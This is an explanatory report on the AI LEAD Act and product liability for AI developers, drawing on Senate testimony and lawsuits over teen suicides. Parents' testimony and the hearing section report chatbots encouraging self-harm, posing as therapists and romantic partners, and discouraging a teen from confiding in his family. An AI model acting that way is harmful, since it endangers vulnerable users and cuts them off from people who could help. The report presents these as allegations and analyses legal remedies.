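# Senator Dick Durbin on AI product liability and the AI LEAD Act

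## Durbin's argument for letting victims sue AI companies

Dick Durbin, a Democratic senator from Illinois and former trial lawyer, entered the House in 1983 and the Senate in 1997. He chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee from 2021 until Republicans took the majority in January 2025, and has since been its ranking member, or most senior Democrat. He did not run again in 2026 and leaves the Senate in January 2027.

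In September 2025 Durbin and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act (S. 2937), short for Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development. The bill would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over harm they cause. Durbin expects companies to build safer AI systems if people injured by those systems can sue. The bill went to the Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced, and the *AI LEAD Act* page on the bill tracker wtfvote.us lists no action since.

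### Product liability in brief

Product liability law holds the makers and sellers of a product responsible for harm caused by its defects. In the United States it is mostly state law, and judges built much of it case by case. If the handle of an electric kettle snaps off and boiling water scalds the person pouring, a negligence rule requires her to show that the manufacturer failed to take reasonable care, for example by using a glue that its engineers knew would soften in heat. Under strict liability, she does not have to prove carelessness. The company pays if the kettle left the factory with a cracked handle, even if it inspected every kettle and no inspection could have caught the crack.

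The strict rule applies most clearly to one-off flaws of that kind. When the complaint is about the design of every kettle, courts in many states ask whether the company could reasonably have chosen a safer design, which is close to asking whether it was careless. Complaints about chatbots are mostly about design.

### The hearing of September 16, 2025

Two weeks before introducing the bill, Durbin announced it at a hearing of the Senate Judiciary Committee's crime subcommittee, which Hawley chaired. The committee's transcript, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), records sworn testimony from three parents, all of whom had already sued.

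A Texas mother, testifying as Jane Doe, said her teenage son downloaded Character.AI in 2023. The app, used for chatting with invented characters, was rated for ages 12 and over. The family had screen-time limits and parental controls. Within months, she said, he was having daily panic attacks, had lost 20 pounds and had begun to harm himself. She said she later found messages in which the chatbot encouraged the self-harm and called killing his parents an understandable response to the limits on his screen time. He was living in a residential treatment center when she testified.

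Megan Garcia, a lawyer from Florida, lost her son Sewell Setzer III to suicide at 14. She testified that Character.AI chatbots had drawn him into sexual role play, posed as romantic partners and as a licensed psychotherapist, and never directed him to a human being when he confided suicidal thoughts. Matthew Raine's son Adam, who had started using ChatGPT for homework, died at 16, in April 2025. By his father's count, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times over six months, six times as often as Adam did, and it discouraged him from letting his family see what he was planning. Senator Amy Klobuchar noted from Raine's written testimony that ChatGPT had also referred Adam to a suicide hotline several times, but had continued the conversation when he ignored the referrals.

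When Durbin asked to hear two survey figures again, Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's use of technology, repeated that three in four children had used AI companions and that 37 percent of parents knew their children were using AI. The figures are not directly comparable, since one covers companion chatbots and the other AI in general. Torney had said earlier that three in four teenagers "are already using" companions, a stronger claim than that they have ever tried one. Durbin then asked each parent what the early warning signs had been. Doe and Garcia said their sons had shut themselves in their rooms. Raine remembered that Adam had avoided him for the last month or so.

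Durbin said in his opening statement that giving victims a day in court was "the quickest way to solve the problem". He said he knew from his time as a trial lawyer that it "gets their attention in a hurry". Later he said that Google had paid $2.7 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer, a founder of Character.AI, and concluded that "if you put a price on this conduct, it'll change."

### The steps of the argument

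Durbin argues, roughly, that AI companies put revenue ahead of safety, that a financial penalty would change this, and that lawsuits are the fastest way to impose one. In his view, people harmed by AI currently cannot be sure that a court will hear their case.

Durbin made the charge about revenue most directly in the press release announcing the bill, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, where he accused "greedy tech companies" of designing chatbots to protect "their own bottom line". Testimony at the hearing gave the charge some support. Raine alleged that OpenAI had squeezed months of safety testing for GPT-4o, the model Adam used, into a single week to beat competitors to market. Torney said that in his group's tests Meta's chatbot gave appropriate help in only about one in five conversations, even when the messages referred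 plainly to suicide. He also said that when the group shared its findings, only Meta's crisis communications staff replied. No witness spoke for the companies; Hawley said he had invited them and they had not come. The testimony is good evidence that grave failures happen and that companies had warning of some of them, but it doesn't show how often harm occurs. The lawsuits have to settle whether a chatbot caused a particular death.

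Liability gives a company a financial reason to add a safeguard when the damages it would avoid exceed the safeguard's cost. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and would prevent injuries worth $30 million. If courts make the company pay for one injury in five, the safeguard saves it $6 million in damages, and managers who look only at the accounts will leave it out. If the company has to pay for half of the injuries, the safeguard saves it $15 million and is worth buying. The effect of liability therefore depends on how often harm leads to payment as well as on the size of each award, which is why Durbin puts so much weight on access to the courts. It also depends on whether developers can tell in advance which design choices will cost them money.

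Two outcomes in 2026 bear on this, though both concern social media rather than chatbots. A California jury awarded $6 million against Meta and YouTube to a young woman known as K.G.M., whose lawyer Durbin questioned that May, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin Questions Witnesses During Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing On Protecting Kids Online*. A single award of that size is trivial for such companies, but many similar cases are pending, and together they are the real threat. Meta then agreed to pay more than $17 billion and make major changes to Facebook and Instagram in a settlement with attorneys general from 52 states, territories and the District of Columbia. Here, financial liability appears to have changed a company's conduct. Yet Durbin responded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin Statement On Meta Paying Landmark Settlement Over Child Safety Concerns*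 that Meta "consistently chooses profits and growth over people and safety" and that Congress still had to regulate. He was speaking before the changes could have had any effect, but he evidently did not think even a very large payment would be enough by itself.

The claim about speed is the weakest of the four when judged by the lawsuits alone. Garcia sued in the autumn of 2024, and at the hearing a year later she was still describing her lawyers' fight against motions to dismiss. The claim is stronger when lawsuits are compared with Congress. Senator Richard Blumenthal reminded the hearing that his Kids Online Safety Act had passed the Senate 91 to 3 and then died in the House, which he blamed on the technology companies. Durbin had doubted for some time that Congress could write detailed rules for AI. While still chairman, he told SAN for its story *Senate chairman says Congress 'hardly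 up to the challenge' of regulating AI* that the responsible committees lacked the necessary knowledge and that he was no expert either. A liability law requires less foresight from legislators because judges and juries apply a general standard to each new product. Durbin still supports direct rules, however, and is a cosponsor of the U.S. Senate's bill *To require artificial intelligence chatbots to implement age verification* (2026), which the Judiciary Committee reported to the full Senate in May 2026.

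The parents complained mainly that the companies kept obstructing their lawsuits. Doe said that Character.AI had pushed her case into private arbitration, where it claimed its liability was capped at $100. Garcia said the company had withheld her son's last messages as trade secrets and had argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, an argument the court had so far rejected. Blumenthal described another defense, that a chatbot is a service and therefore not subject to product liability. The AI LEAD Act would address that defense by defining AI systems as products. Still, all three families had sued under existing law, and K.G.M. won without a new federal statute. The bill would make such cases more predictable, because plaintiffs would no longer have to begin by persuading a judge that software can be a product.

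The American Association for Justice, the trial lawyers' association, whose members would bring these suits, endorsed the bill. The AI company Bria AI also endorsed it, and its chief strategy officer saw the greatest value in clear standards for responsible development, more than in punishment after the fact.

### The comparison with tobacco

Durbin's confidence that making companies pay changes their conduct comes from his fight against tobacco. His father, who smoked two packs a day, died of lung cancer at 53, when Durbin was 14. In 1986, stuck in the smoking section of a flight from Phoenix, Durbin decided to seek a ban on smoking on airplanes. His amendment became law in 1988 for flights of up to two hours, and Congress extended it to all domestic flights in 1990. At the chatbot hearing, he said that 25 percent of children "in grade schools" were using tobacco products when he began,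 and that fewer than 5 percent do now. After the California verdict, he said in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin Statement On California Jury Ruling Against Meta, YouTube In Landmark Trial* that "Big Tech has become Big Tobacco".

Durbin's figures are right for cigarettes but too optimistic for tobacco as a whole. The latest national survey when he spoke was from 2024. *Tobacco Product Use Among Middle and High School Students* (Jamal, Park-Lee et al.) reports that 10.1 percent of high school students in that survey had used a tobacco product in the previous 30 days. In the 2025 survey, the share was 7.2 percent for middle and high school students together, according to the FDA's *National Youth Tobacco Survey*. Most of that use is vaping, which Durbin immediately acknowledged was still a problem. Only 1.8 percent of high school students were current cigarette smokers in 2025, according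 to Richardson (2026), writing for the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids.

Durbin's starting figure for youth smoking varies. In May 2026 he said that 27 percent of high school students smoked when the airplane ban passed, as his office reported in *Durbin Questions NIH Director, Rips Trump Administration For Bowing To Big Tobacco* (2026). That is close to the 27.5 percent that the federal Youth Risk Behavior Survey found in 1991, and it is more plausible than his other version, a quarter of grade-school children. But the same survey also complicates his account, because it shows that teenage smoking rose after the ban, to 36.4 percent in 1997, before beginning its long fall.

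Lawsuits were one of several possible causes of the fall in smoking. Durbin's own victory, the ban on smoking on airplanes, was a statute. His office's *Durbin Marks 36th Anniversary of Banning Smoking on Airplanes* (2026) attributes the fall to smoke-free places, higher taxes and better awareness of the harm, and does not mention litigation. KSL's *Teen smoking and other tobacco use drop to lowest level* reports that officials explained the 2024 decline in a similar way, citing higher prices, education campaigns, age limits and tougher enforcement. Litigation did contribute to some of these changes. In 1998 the largest cigarette makers settled with 46 states for roughly $206 billion over 25 years, raised their prices to pay for it, and gave up billboards and cartoon characters. Teenage smoking began to fall at about the same time. But governments were also raising cigarette taxes in those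 years, so a simple before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of the fall the lawsuits caused.

Individual smokers sued cigarette companies for about four decades and nearly always lost. State attorneys general brought the suits that changed the industry, seeking to recover public medical costs, and attorneys general also obtained the $17 billion from Meta. The tobacco litigation supports Durbin's belief that law can restrain a rich and well-connected industry, but it gives much weaker support to the idea that suits by victims are the quick way to do it.

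### Whether product liability makes products safer

Legal scholars disagree about this even for ordinary goods. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), the law-and-economics scholars A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued that product liability does little to make many widely sold products safer, because companies already lose customers when their products hurt people and have to meet regulators' minimum standards. The studies they reviewed, on small aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine, gave little evidence that liability had reduced accidents. They judged this benefit small compared with the legal expenses, which average more than a dollar for every dollar that victims receive through the courts. They added that insurance already covers many of the victims' losses.

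John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky, scholars of tort law (the law of civil wrongs), replied the same year in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*. They objected that studies of three products cannot support a conclusion about products in general, and that failing to detect an effect is weak evidence that there is none. They also argued that product liability gives an injured person the power to hold the company that wronged her to account, and that counting only accidents and legal fees leaves out the value of that power.

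Polinsky and Shavell are most skeptical of product liability where markets and regulators are strong, which does not describe chatbots for teenagers well. Almost no federal safety rules cover these chatbots, and parents who do not know that their children use one cannot take their business elsewhere. By Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning, liability therefore has more to add for chatbots than for cars. The legal costs would remain, and they might be higher, since proving what a conversation did to a person's mind is harder than proving that a brake failed. Durbin's deterrence argument is reasonable, though there is no direct evidence yet that liability makes AI systems safer. His argument for giving victims a day in court does not depend on deterrence.

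### Durbin on AI in 2026

Most of Durbin's statements on technology in 2026 concern children and social media, but he has also spoken about AI at hearings on other subjects. In April, at a hearing on Chinese theft of American innovation, he attacked President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China in return for a 25 percent cut, asking "Are we selling our souls here". In August, at a hearing on the use of AI and personal data to set prices for individual consumers, he asked a marketing professor, "Does the consumer have a chance?", according to his office's *Durbin Questions Witnesses On Protecting Consumers' Privacy During Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2026).

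In these remarks, Durbin describes harm to identifiable people or to the country's position against a rival. Catastrophic risk, the possibility that AI could cause mass death or escape human control, came up at the April hearing, but a witness raised it. When Durbin asked about the government's role in AI research, Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group, answered that companies were "deadly serious" about building machines to outperform humans at everything, according to his office's *Durbin Questions Witnesses During Senate Judiciary Committee Hearing On China's Theft* (2026). His remark to SAN about unprepared committees appeared in a story about a government-commissioned report that raised the prospect of human extinction, but he neither endorsed nor dismissed that prospect. A handful of statements cannot show that he has never addressed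 the subject, but these show that his case for the AI LEAD Act starts from people like the three families at the hearing, who can name the product and the injury.

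## What an injured person would have to prove under the AI LEAD Act

The AI LEAD Act would let an injured person hold the developer of an AI system liable on any one of four grounds: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or strict liability for a defective and unreasonably dangerous product. On each ground, she would have to prove her case by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely true than not. She would also have to show that the failure was "a proximate cause" of her harm, meaning a cause close enough for the law to hold the developer responsible, though not necessarily the only cause.

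### AI system, harm and design

The bill's stated purpose is to set standards for "advanced" AI products, but its definition of an AI system doesn't require any level of sophistication. It covers any software, data system, application, tool or utility that can make or facilitate predictions, recommendations, actions or decisions for a given set of objectives. The system must also use machine learning, statistical or symbolic models, or other computational methods, "whether dynamic or static", that affect or facilitate actions or decisions. A symbolic model follows rules that people wrote, and a static method doesn't change with use, so a product can meet the definition without learning from data.

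A credit score easily fits the bill's definition of an AI system, since a statistical model predicts whether a borrower will repay and a lender acts on the prediction. An ordinary spreadsheet probably fits too. If an accountant builds one that projects a bakery's sales from last year's figures, and the owner uses it to decide how much to borrow, a fixed formula has facilitated a prediction and a decision. The accountant would then be a developer, because the bill applies that term to anyone who designs or codes an AI system for someone else's use. The definition Congress adopted in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 is narrower. It covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, with no mention of "facilitating" them or of static methods.

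A court might read the bill more narrowly because of the word "advanced", and the accountant would owe nothing unless the bakery could prove one of the four claims. But the bakery could sue over more kinds of harm than it can now. Product liability suits usually concern injured people and damaged property, and courts in most states don't allow them for purely financial losses. The bill's definition of harm includes financial and reputational injury, so the bakery could sue over a ruinous loan, and a borrower could sue if a faulty credit score led a lender to deny him a mortgage. The definition also covers mental anguish, emotional distress, and "distortion of a person's behavior that would be highly offensive to a reasonable ...".

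That last phrase is unclear. The "highly offensive" test comes from privacy law, where it separates serious intrusions from petty ones. Applied to behavior, it might refer to the change in how the person acts or to how the AI system caused that change. The test may or may not also apply to emotional distress. If it does not, any distress a claimant could prove would count. Lanphear (2025), a Reed Smith lawyer, asked on a drug and device litigation blog what behavioral distortion is and how anyone would show it.

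The bill's definition of design is inconsistent. Design means the "intended or known material characteristics" of the AI system, yet it includes "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear" in it, which were neither intended nor known when the developer released the system. Design also covers the choice of training data, training, testing, auditing and fine-tuning. The wording may come from the bill's sources. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* traces the bill partly to a model act from the American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model bills for state legislators, and notes that "development" replaces "manufacturing". What a kettle's maker intended is nearly the same as what the factory usually produces, but the developers of a language model choose the data and the training method and then have to find out what the model does.

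The more natural reading is that developers are responsible for whatever behavior their training usually produces, whether or not they foresaw it, because otherwise the reference to unexpected behaviors would have almost no effect. A developer would argue that the opening words limit the rest, so that an unexpected behavior becomes part of the design only once the company learns of it. Even under the broader reading, a claimant alleging careless design would have to prove that the risk was foreseeable. A company may be unable to predict a particular sentence and still foresee that a chatbot trained to be agreeable will sometimes agree with a person who wants to die.

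### The four claims applied to a companion chatbot

Suppose a 14-year-old tells a companion chatbot over several weeks that he wants to die. The chatbot stays in character as his girlfriend, keeps him talking, and never directs him to a parent, a doctor or a crisis line. He survives a suicide attempt with lasting injuries, and his parents sue the developer on his behalf.

To prove careless design, the parents would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. They would also have to identify a reasonable alternative design and show that it would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and that leaving it out made the chatbot not reasonably safe. The obvious candidate is software that recognizes suicidal messages, stops the role play and displays a crisis line. The parents might be able to use the company's other products to prove that this was feasible. Adam Raine's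 parents allege that OpenAI blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use the same technology on conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The developer would reply that such a filter also cuts off teenagers who are writing sad fiction, or that the boy would have ignored the crisis line. The claim could fail if the jury accepted either answer.

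The parents would not have to prove an alternative design if the existing one was "manifestly unreasonable". The bill does not define the phrase, but it fits products that are very dangerous and nearly useless, such as a toy gun that fires pellets hard enough to blind a child. A romantic chatbot marketed to children might qualify. But a court could just as easily decide that the complaint is really about a missing safeguard, and require the parents to prove that the safeguard was feasible.

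The bill would also let a jury infer a defect from the circumstances, without proof of exactly what went wrong. The incident would have to be of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect, and not solely the result of other causes. This would help someone injured by a bottle that exploded on a shelf, but it would do little for these parents, because suicide attempts often happen where no chatbot is involved. They would do better to rely on the chat logs. Lanphear doubts that anyone can yet say what "ordinarily" happens with a large model, since its output varies with the training data, the guardrails and the prompt. She also points out that state courts usually make claimants rule out other reasonable causes, which is harder than showing that those causes were not solely responsible.

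It would help the parents more if the chatbot had violated an applicable safety statute or regulation, because the court would then have to treat it as defective with respect to the risks that the rule addresses. The same would apply to a claim about warnings. If Congress passes the age-verification bill that Durbin cosponsors, a company that admitted the boy without checking his age could be in this position, though his parents would still have to connect the violation to his injuries. A company that obeyed every rule could offer that as evidence but could still lose. Lanphear calls this arrangement biased and notes that the European Union's new product liability directive only presumes a defect when a company breaks the rules. Yet there is a good reason not to let compliance settle the matter, because a company can obey the few rules that cover chatbots while ignoring a danger it knows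 about.

**Inadequate warning.** The parents would have to prove that the developer took too little care over its warnings or instructions, and that it knew of the risk or should have foreseen it from the scientific knowledge of the time. They would not have to show an alternative design. An adequate warning is one that a reasonably prudent person would have given, in terms that an ordinary user could understand. Developers would not have to warn about open and obvious risks, but the bill would presume that a risk is not obvious to a user under 18. If the company argued that every 14-year-old knows a chatbot is no substitute for a therapist, it would need evidence to overcome this presumption, assuming that courts allowed it to try.

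Under the bill, a court would assess the developer's knowledge as of the time the product "left the developer's control". A chatbot runs on the company's servers, and the company can change it after release, so the court would have to decide whether that time was the first release, the latest update or perhaps the last conversation. A later date would favor the parents, because the company would have had more time to learn of the danger.

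An injured person would also have to show that a warning would have made a difference. Megan Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off Character.AI if she had known the dangers. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida accepted this as enough for her claim to proceed. The law professor Eric Goldman wondered whether a parent who did not use the app would have seen a warning at all (*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*), and a company could raise that question before a jury.

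A claim for **breach of express warranty** depends on what the company told people. A warranty is any material, positive statement, promise or description concerning the AI system, and if the system fails to match it, how careful the company was doesn't matter. If an app-store page promised that the chatbot refers users in crisis to a helpline, and it didn't refer the boy, his parents would have a strong claim, provided that the missing referral contributed to his injuries. A statement of good intentions would support a much weaker claim. For example, Character.AI said in a statement quoted by the Free Speech Center that its "goal is to provide a space that is engaging and safe", which describes an aim but promises no particular safeguard. A company could avoid most warranty claims by promising less.

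Under strict liability, the parents would have to prove that the chatbot was in "a defective condition unreasonably dangerous" when the developer released it, and that this condition caused the harm. As with the kettle's cracked handle, taking care would not protect the developer from liability. The developer would not be liable if the harm came solely from a substantial modification, for instance if another business had removed the crisis referrals in a way the developer neither authorized nor could reasonably have anticipated.

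The AI LEAD Act would extend strict liability to products "used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner", which would weaken a defense that OpenAI has already raised. Kang (2025) reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* that the company blamed Adam Raine's death on his misuse of ChatGPT. If confiding in a companion chatbot counts as misuse, any developer should expect it.

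Causation would be the developer's best defense against all four claims. OpenAI also answered that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The developer in the example could not cite any such referrals, but its lawyers would look for earlier signs of depression in the boy's medical and school records. Finding them would not end the case, because the chatbot need only be one proximate cause, but the parents would still have to convince a jury that it contributed.

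### Whether strict liability requires a safer design

The bill does not make clear whether the parents could avoid proving a reasonable alternative design by suing under strict liability. It requires that proof for design claims "as described in subsection (a)(1)", the provision on careless design. But the same sentence describes those claims as alleging that a product is "unreasonably dangerous", a phrase the bill otherwise uses for strict liability.

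The literal wording of the cross-reference favors the parents, because the bill's separate rules for strict liability do not mention an alternative design. A law firm's summary in the National Law Review likewise mentions the alternative design only under defective design. The company would reply that this makes no sense, because a claimant who proved carelessness would then have to prove more than one who did not. Few people would bother to allege careless design, although they would give up something by avoiding it, because neither the inference from circumstances nor the rule on safety violations expressly extends to strict liability.

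Much would depend on the meaning of "defective condition," which the bill does not define. The phrase comes from an influential 1965 restatement of American tort law, and courts applying it often ask whether a product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the Raines rely on a test of this kind in their California suit. Under it, the parents in the example could win by persuading a jury that families do not expect a companion app to keep a suicidal child talking. If courts also required proof of an alternative design, strict liability for a bad design would be close to negligence. Durbin and Hawley's section-by-section summary lists the four claims but does not resolve the point. Courts could disagree about it for years, although one of the bill's declared aims is to make outcomes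 more predictable.

### Product, service or speech

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway considered in Garcia's case both defenses described at the Senate hearing: that a chatbot is a service, and that the First Amendment protects its output. Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, and its co-defendants had asked her to dismiss the suit, so she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true and decide whether they amounted to a valid claim.

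Conway held that the company could invoke its users' First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's words. But at that early stage of the case, she was "not prepared to hold" that those words were speech. The company had compared chatbots to video games, which the Supreme Court has held are protected speech. Conway replied that the company had to explain why words assembled by a language model express anything, not just point to a resemblance. She drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human being has made an expressive choice when a platform lets an AI tool decide what to remove.

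Judge Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida concluded that Character.AI was a product for Garcia's claims that arose from defects in the app, but not for those that arose from the ideas expressed in it. The alleged defects included the lack of age checks, the lack of a way to report problems, and the characters' human mannerisms. Courts generally do not treat ideas, words and images as products, and Conway cited a decision refusing to apply strict liability to Dungeons & Dragons literature. But a Florida trial court had treated Lyft's app as a product when an injured person claimed that its design had distracted a driver.

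Under Conway's distinction, the missing crisis referral in the example would count as part of the product, while the tender messages to the boy would be much closer to expression. The parents would probably complain about both. Goldman calls the distinction illusory because nobody can discuss the app's defects without discussing what it communicates. He has a point about the mannerisms, which consist largely of words, but his objection is weaker for age checks, which a company can add without changing the dialogue.

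In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle several families' suits (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The court dismissed Garcia's case without a trial and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the deal or reopen the case (JURIST, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*). The reasoning in Conway's ruling can persuade other judges but does not bind them.

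The Raines sued in California state court, and their *Raine v. OpenAI, First Amended Complaint* alleges strict liability and negligence, each for the design and for the warnings. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a judge coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI, including theirs, and paused them until a trial judge took over. The order is titled *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (San Francisco Superior Court, 2026), but whether ChatGPT is a product was still an open question in late May, when OpenAI was calling it a software-based service, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). Meanwhile, a federal judge had let another wrongful death suit against OpenAI go ahead, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports. He found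 that the state cases would not resolve all of that suit's claims, a finding that did not concern whether ChatGPT is a product.

Claimants can win without proving that the technology is a product. In 2023 a California judge ruled that social media platforms are not products under product liability law but allowed negligence claims to continue (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026). In March 2026 a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. The bill would prevent defendants from defeating federal claims by arguing that AI is a service rather than a product. This would allow strict liability claims but leave other defenses in place. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Foreseeability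 would still matter under the bill, especially in claims about design and warnings.

### The objections and the sponsors' replies

Congress cannot remove the First Amendment defense by statute. In the bill's findings, the sponsors assert that it sets rules for product liability "without implicating expressive speech". This finding might encourage judges to confine the law to design features, much as Conway did, but it would not bind them on a constitutional question. The bill's operative sections do not exempt speech, and they would allow claims for reputational injury and emotional distress, which a chatbot causes mainly through words.

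The problem is clearest when the injury is to reputation. Suppose a chatbot falsely tells users that a mayor took bribes. Since 1974 the Supreme Court has barred liability without fault for defamation, at least on matters of public concern, and public officials have to prove more than carelessness. A strict liability award to the mayor would almost certainly be unconstitutional.

Critics of the *Garcia* ruling want much wider protection. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that Conway should have recognized the output as speech, and *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the free-speech group FIRE, calls her analysis cursory. They are probably right that a chatbot's sentences are speech in some sense, since people read them for their meaning, but that doesn't mean the Constitution protects a company from every suit over a missing safeguard. Goldman went further and argued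 that an app cannot be defective for failing to check ages, because the government may not require age checks online. The Supreme Court has since undercut that argument by upholding, in June 2025, a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to verify their visitors' ages.

The bill's breadth is easier to fix. Congress could exclude spreadsheets from the definition of an AI system and define behavioral distortion without weakening the parents' case, because that case rests on physical injury and involves a chatbot that any sensible definition would cover. Lanphear thinks the bill is unlikely to pass as written.

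The libertarian magazine Reason objects that the bill would slow American companies down. Its *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* predicts that developers would spend time and money "bubble-wrapping their tools" instead of using them to keep the country's lead in AI. Durbin and Hawley reply in *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* that "Innovation and safety are not mutually exclusive" and that the bill does not prescribe particular steps. Neither side estimates the cost. The sponsors are right that a company could choose its own safeguards, but it would not know whether they were enough until a jury decided. Large AI companies can insure against that uncertainty or absorb it more easily than the accountant who built the bakery's spreadsheet.

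## Who could sue, who would pay, and which state laws would stand

The AI LEAD Act would make developers pay for most injuries that AI systems cause. A business that only uses an AI system, which the bill calls a deployer, would pay in limited circumstances. Under current law, it "remains unsettled" whether AI companies are responsible for securing their models or whether users share responsibility for what they tell the models to do, according to Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, quoted in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026).

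### When a deployer would pay

Under section 102, a deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the AI system or intentionally misused it. A substantial modification is a deliberate change to the system's purpose, function or design that the developer neither authorized nor could reasonably have anticipated. Changes that only reduce a risk don't count. Misuse must be contrary to the system's intended use and must be "the" proximate cause of the harm. Elsewhere the bill requires only "a" proximate cause, so a court might require misuse to be the main cause, or even the only one.

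A use the developer intended is neither a modification nor misuse. If the developer hasn't specified an intended use, the court would infer one from the target market and how the developer distributed the system. This gives developers a reason to define the intended use narrowly. A company that sells a general chatbot to hospitals while stating that nobody should use it for medical questions could later accuse every hospital of misuse. The hospital would answer that the company had sought hospitals as customers, but under the bill the target market matters only when the developer hasn't specified an intended use.

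Section 302 would let a court hold a deployer that did nothing wrong liable to the same extent as the developer if the developer is insolvent, outside the court's jurisdiction, or otherwise impossible to hold to account. The court would have to dismiss the deployer if the developer is in the case and able to pay, and the deployer has neither modified nor misused the system. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) indicates that the deployer would have to request this dismissal.

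For example, a clinic licenses a chatbot to answer patients' questions about their medicines. The clinic switches off the step that checks doses, a change the developer neither authorized nor expected. A separate defect in the chatbot makes it confuse two drugs with similar names. A patient takes the wrong drug at the wrong dose and suffers $1 million of harm. The jury finds the developer 70 percent at fault and the clinic 30 percent.

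On the most literal reading of the bill, a solvent developer would owe $700,000 and the clinic $300,000. But the bill is oddly worded, making each company "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". Joint and several liability normally lets the patient collect the whole million from either company, which then has to recover the other's share, while liability for a portion normally means that each company pays only its own share. Durbin and Hawley mention joint and several liability in their section-by-section summary without limiting it to a portion, so they may have intended to let the patient collect everything from one defendant. If both companies can pay, she gets the full million under either reading.

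If the developer is insolvent and the patient sues only the clinic, the clinic would owe its own $300,000 and could also have to cover the developer's $700,000. The bill would let the clinic seek that $700,000 and its legal costs from the developer, but a claim against an insolvent company is often worth very little. The rule that could make the clinic cover the developer's share applies only when the developer "is not a party" to the case. If the developer is a defendant and runs out of money before the judgment, the court could not dismiss the clinic, but the bill does not clearly make the clinic pay the developer's share. The patient might have to drop the developer from her suit to get the full amount.

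Making a clinic pay for another company's defect is harsh, but otherwise the patient would bear the loss. The rule would also give businesses a reason to buy AI systems from developers with money or insurance, which would protect patients but make it harder for start-ups to win customers.

### Contracts that block a lawsuit

Durbin's argument depends on victims reaching a court, and a company can prevent that with its terms of service. Jane Doe told the Senate Judiciary Committee that Character.AI based its demand for arbitration and its $100 cap on liability on a contract her son "supposedly signed when he was 15". Once the company got the arbitration it had demanded, she said, it refused to take part. She also said it compelled her son to give a deposition while he was in a mental health institution, against the advice of the people treating him.

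Section 201 would prohibit and make unenforceable any terms that waive a right, forbid "any forum or procedure", or unreasonably limit liability. It would protect claims under both state law and the act. A $100 cap on liability, for example, would be unreasonable when a child needs residential treatment.

A court is less certain to void the arbitration clause. The clause proscribes a forum by keeping the family out of court, but the bill never mentions arbitration, and a 1925 federal law requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements. In *CompuCredit v. Greenwood* (2012), the Supreme Court enforced an arbitration clause even though a consumer law referred to a "right to sue" and voided waivers of consumers' rights, because that law did not address arbitration. Doe's lawyers would have a better argument under section 201, since its ban on restricting the forum would do little if it didn't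 cover arbitration clauses. Congress could remove the doubt by naming arbitration, as it did in a 2022 law on sexual assault and harassment claims.

The same ban would apply to contracts between developers and deployers. A developer could not cap its liability to the clinic at $100 and leave the clinic to bear the cost of a defective chatbot.

### Time limits and past harm

An injured person would have four years to sue from the day they discovered, or with reasonable care should have discovered, both the harm and its cause. For a child, the four years would not start before the child's 18th birthday. A boy harmed at 14, whose family learned at once that a chatbot was responsible, could therefore sue until he turned 22. If he could not reasonably have discovered the chatbot's role until he was 20, he could sue until he turned 24.

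His parents would have less time for any claim of their own, such as one for the loss of their son's companionship. The pause applies only to a suit "brought by that person", meaning the child, so the parents' four years would run out when he was 18. The bill doesn't make clear whether the pause would continue for the estate of a child who died. Parents in the position of Megan Garcia or Matthew Raine would be safer suing within four years of discovering the cause.

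Section 501 would apply the act to every suit filed after it became law, even if the conduct and the harm came earlier. Companies can object that this is unfair, because they would be liable for designs they chose under different rules. Durbin's deterrence argument does not support the provision either, since no penalty can change how a company designed a chatbot it released in 2023. His argument for giving victims a day in court is a better reason for it, because without section 501 a family whose injury prompted the bill could not sue under the act.

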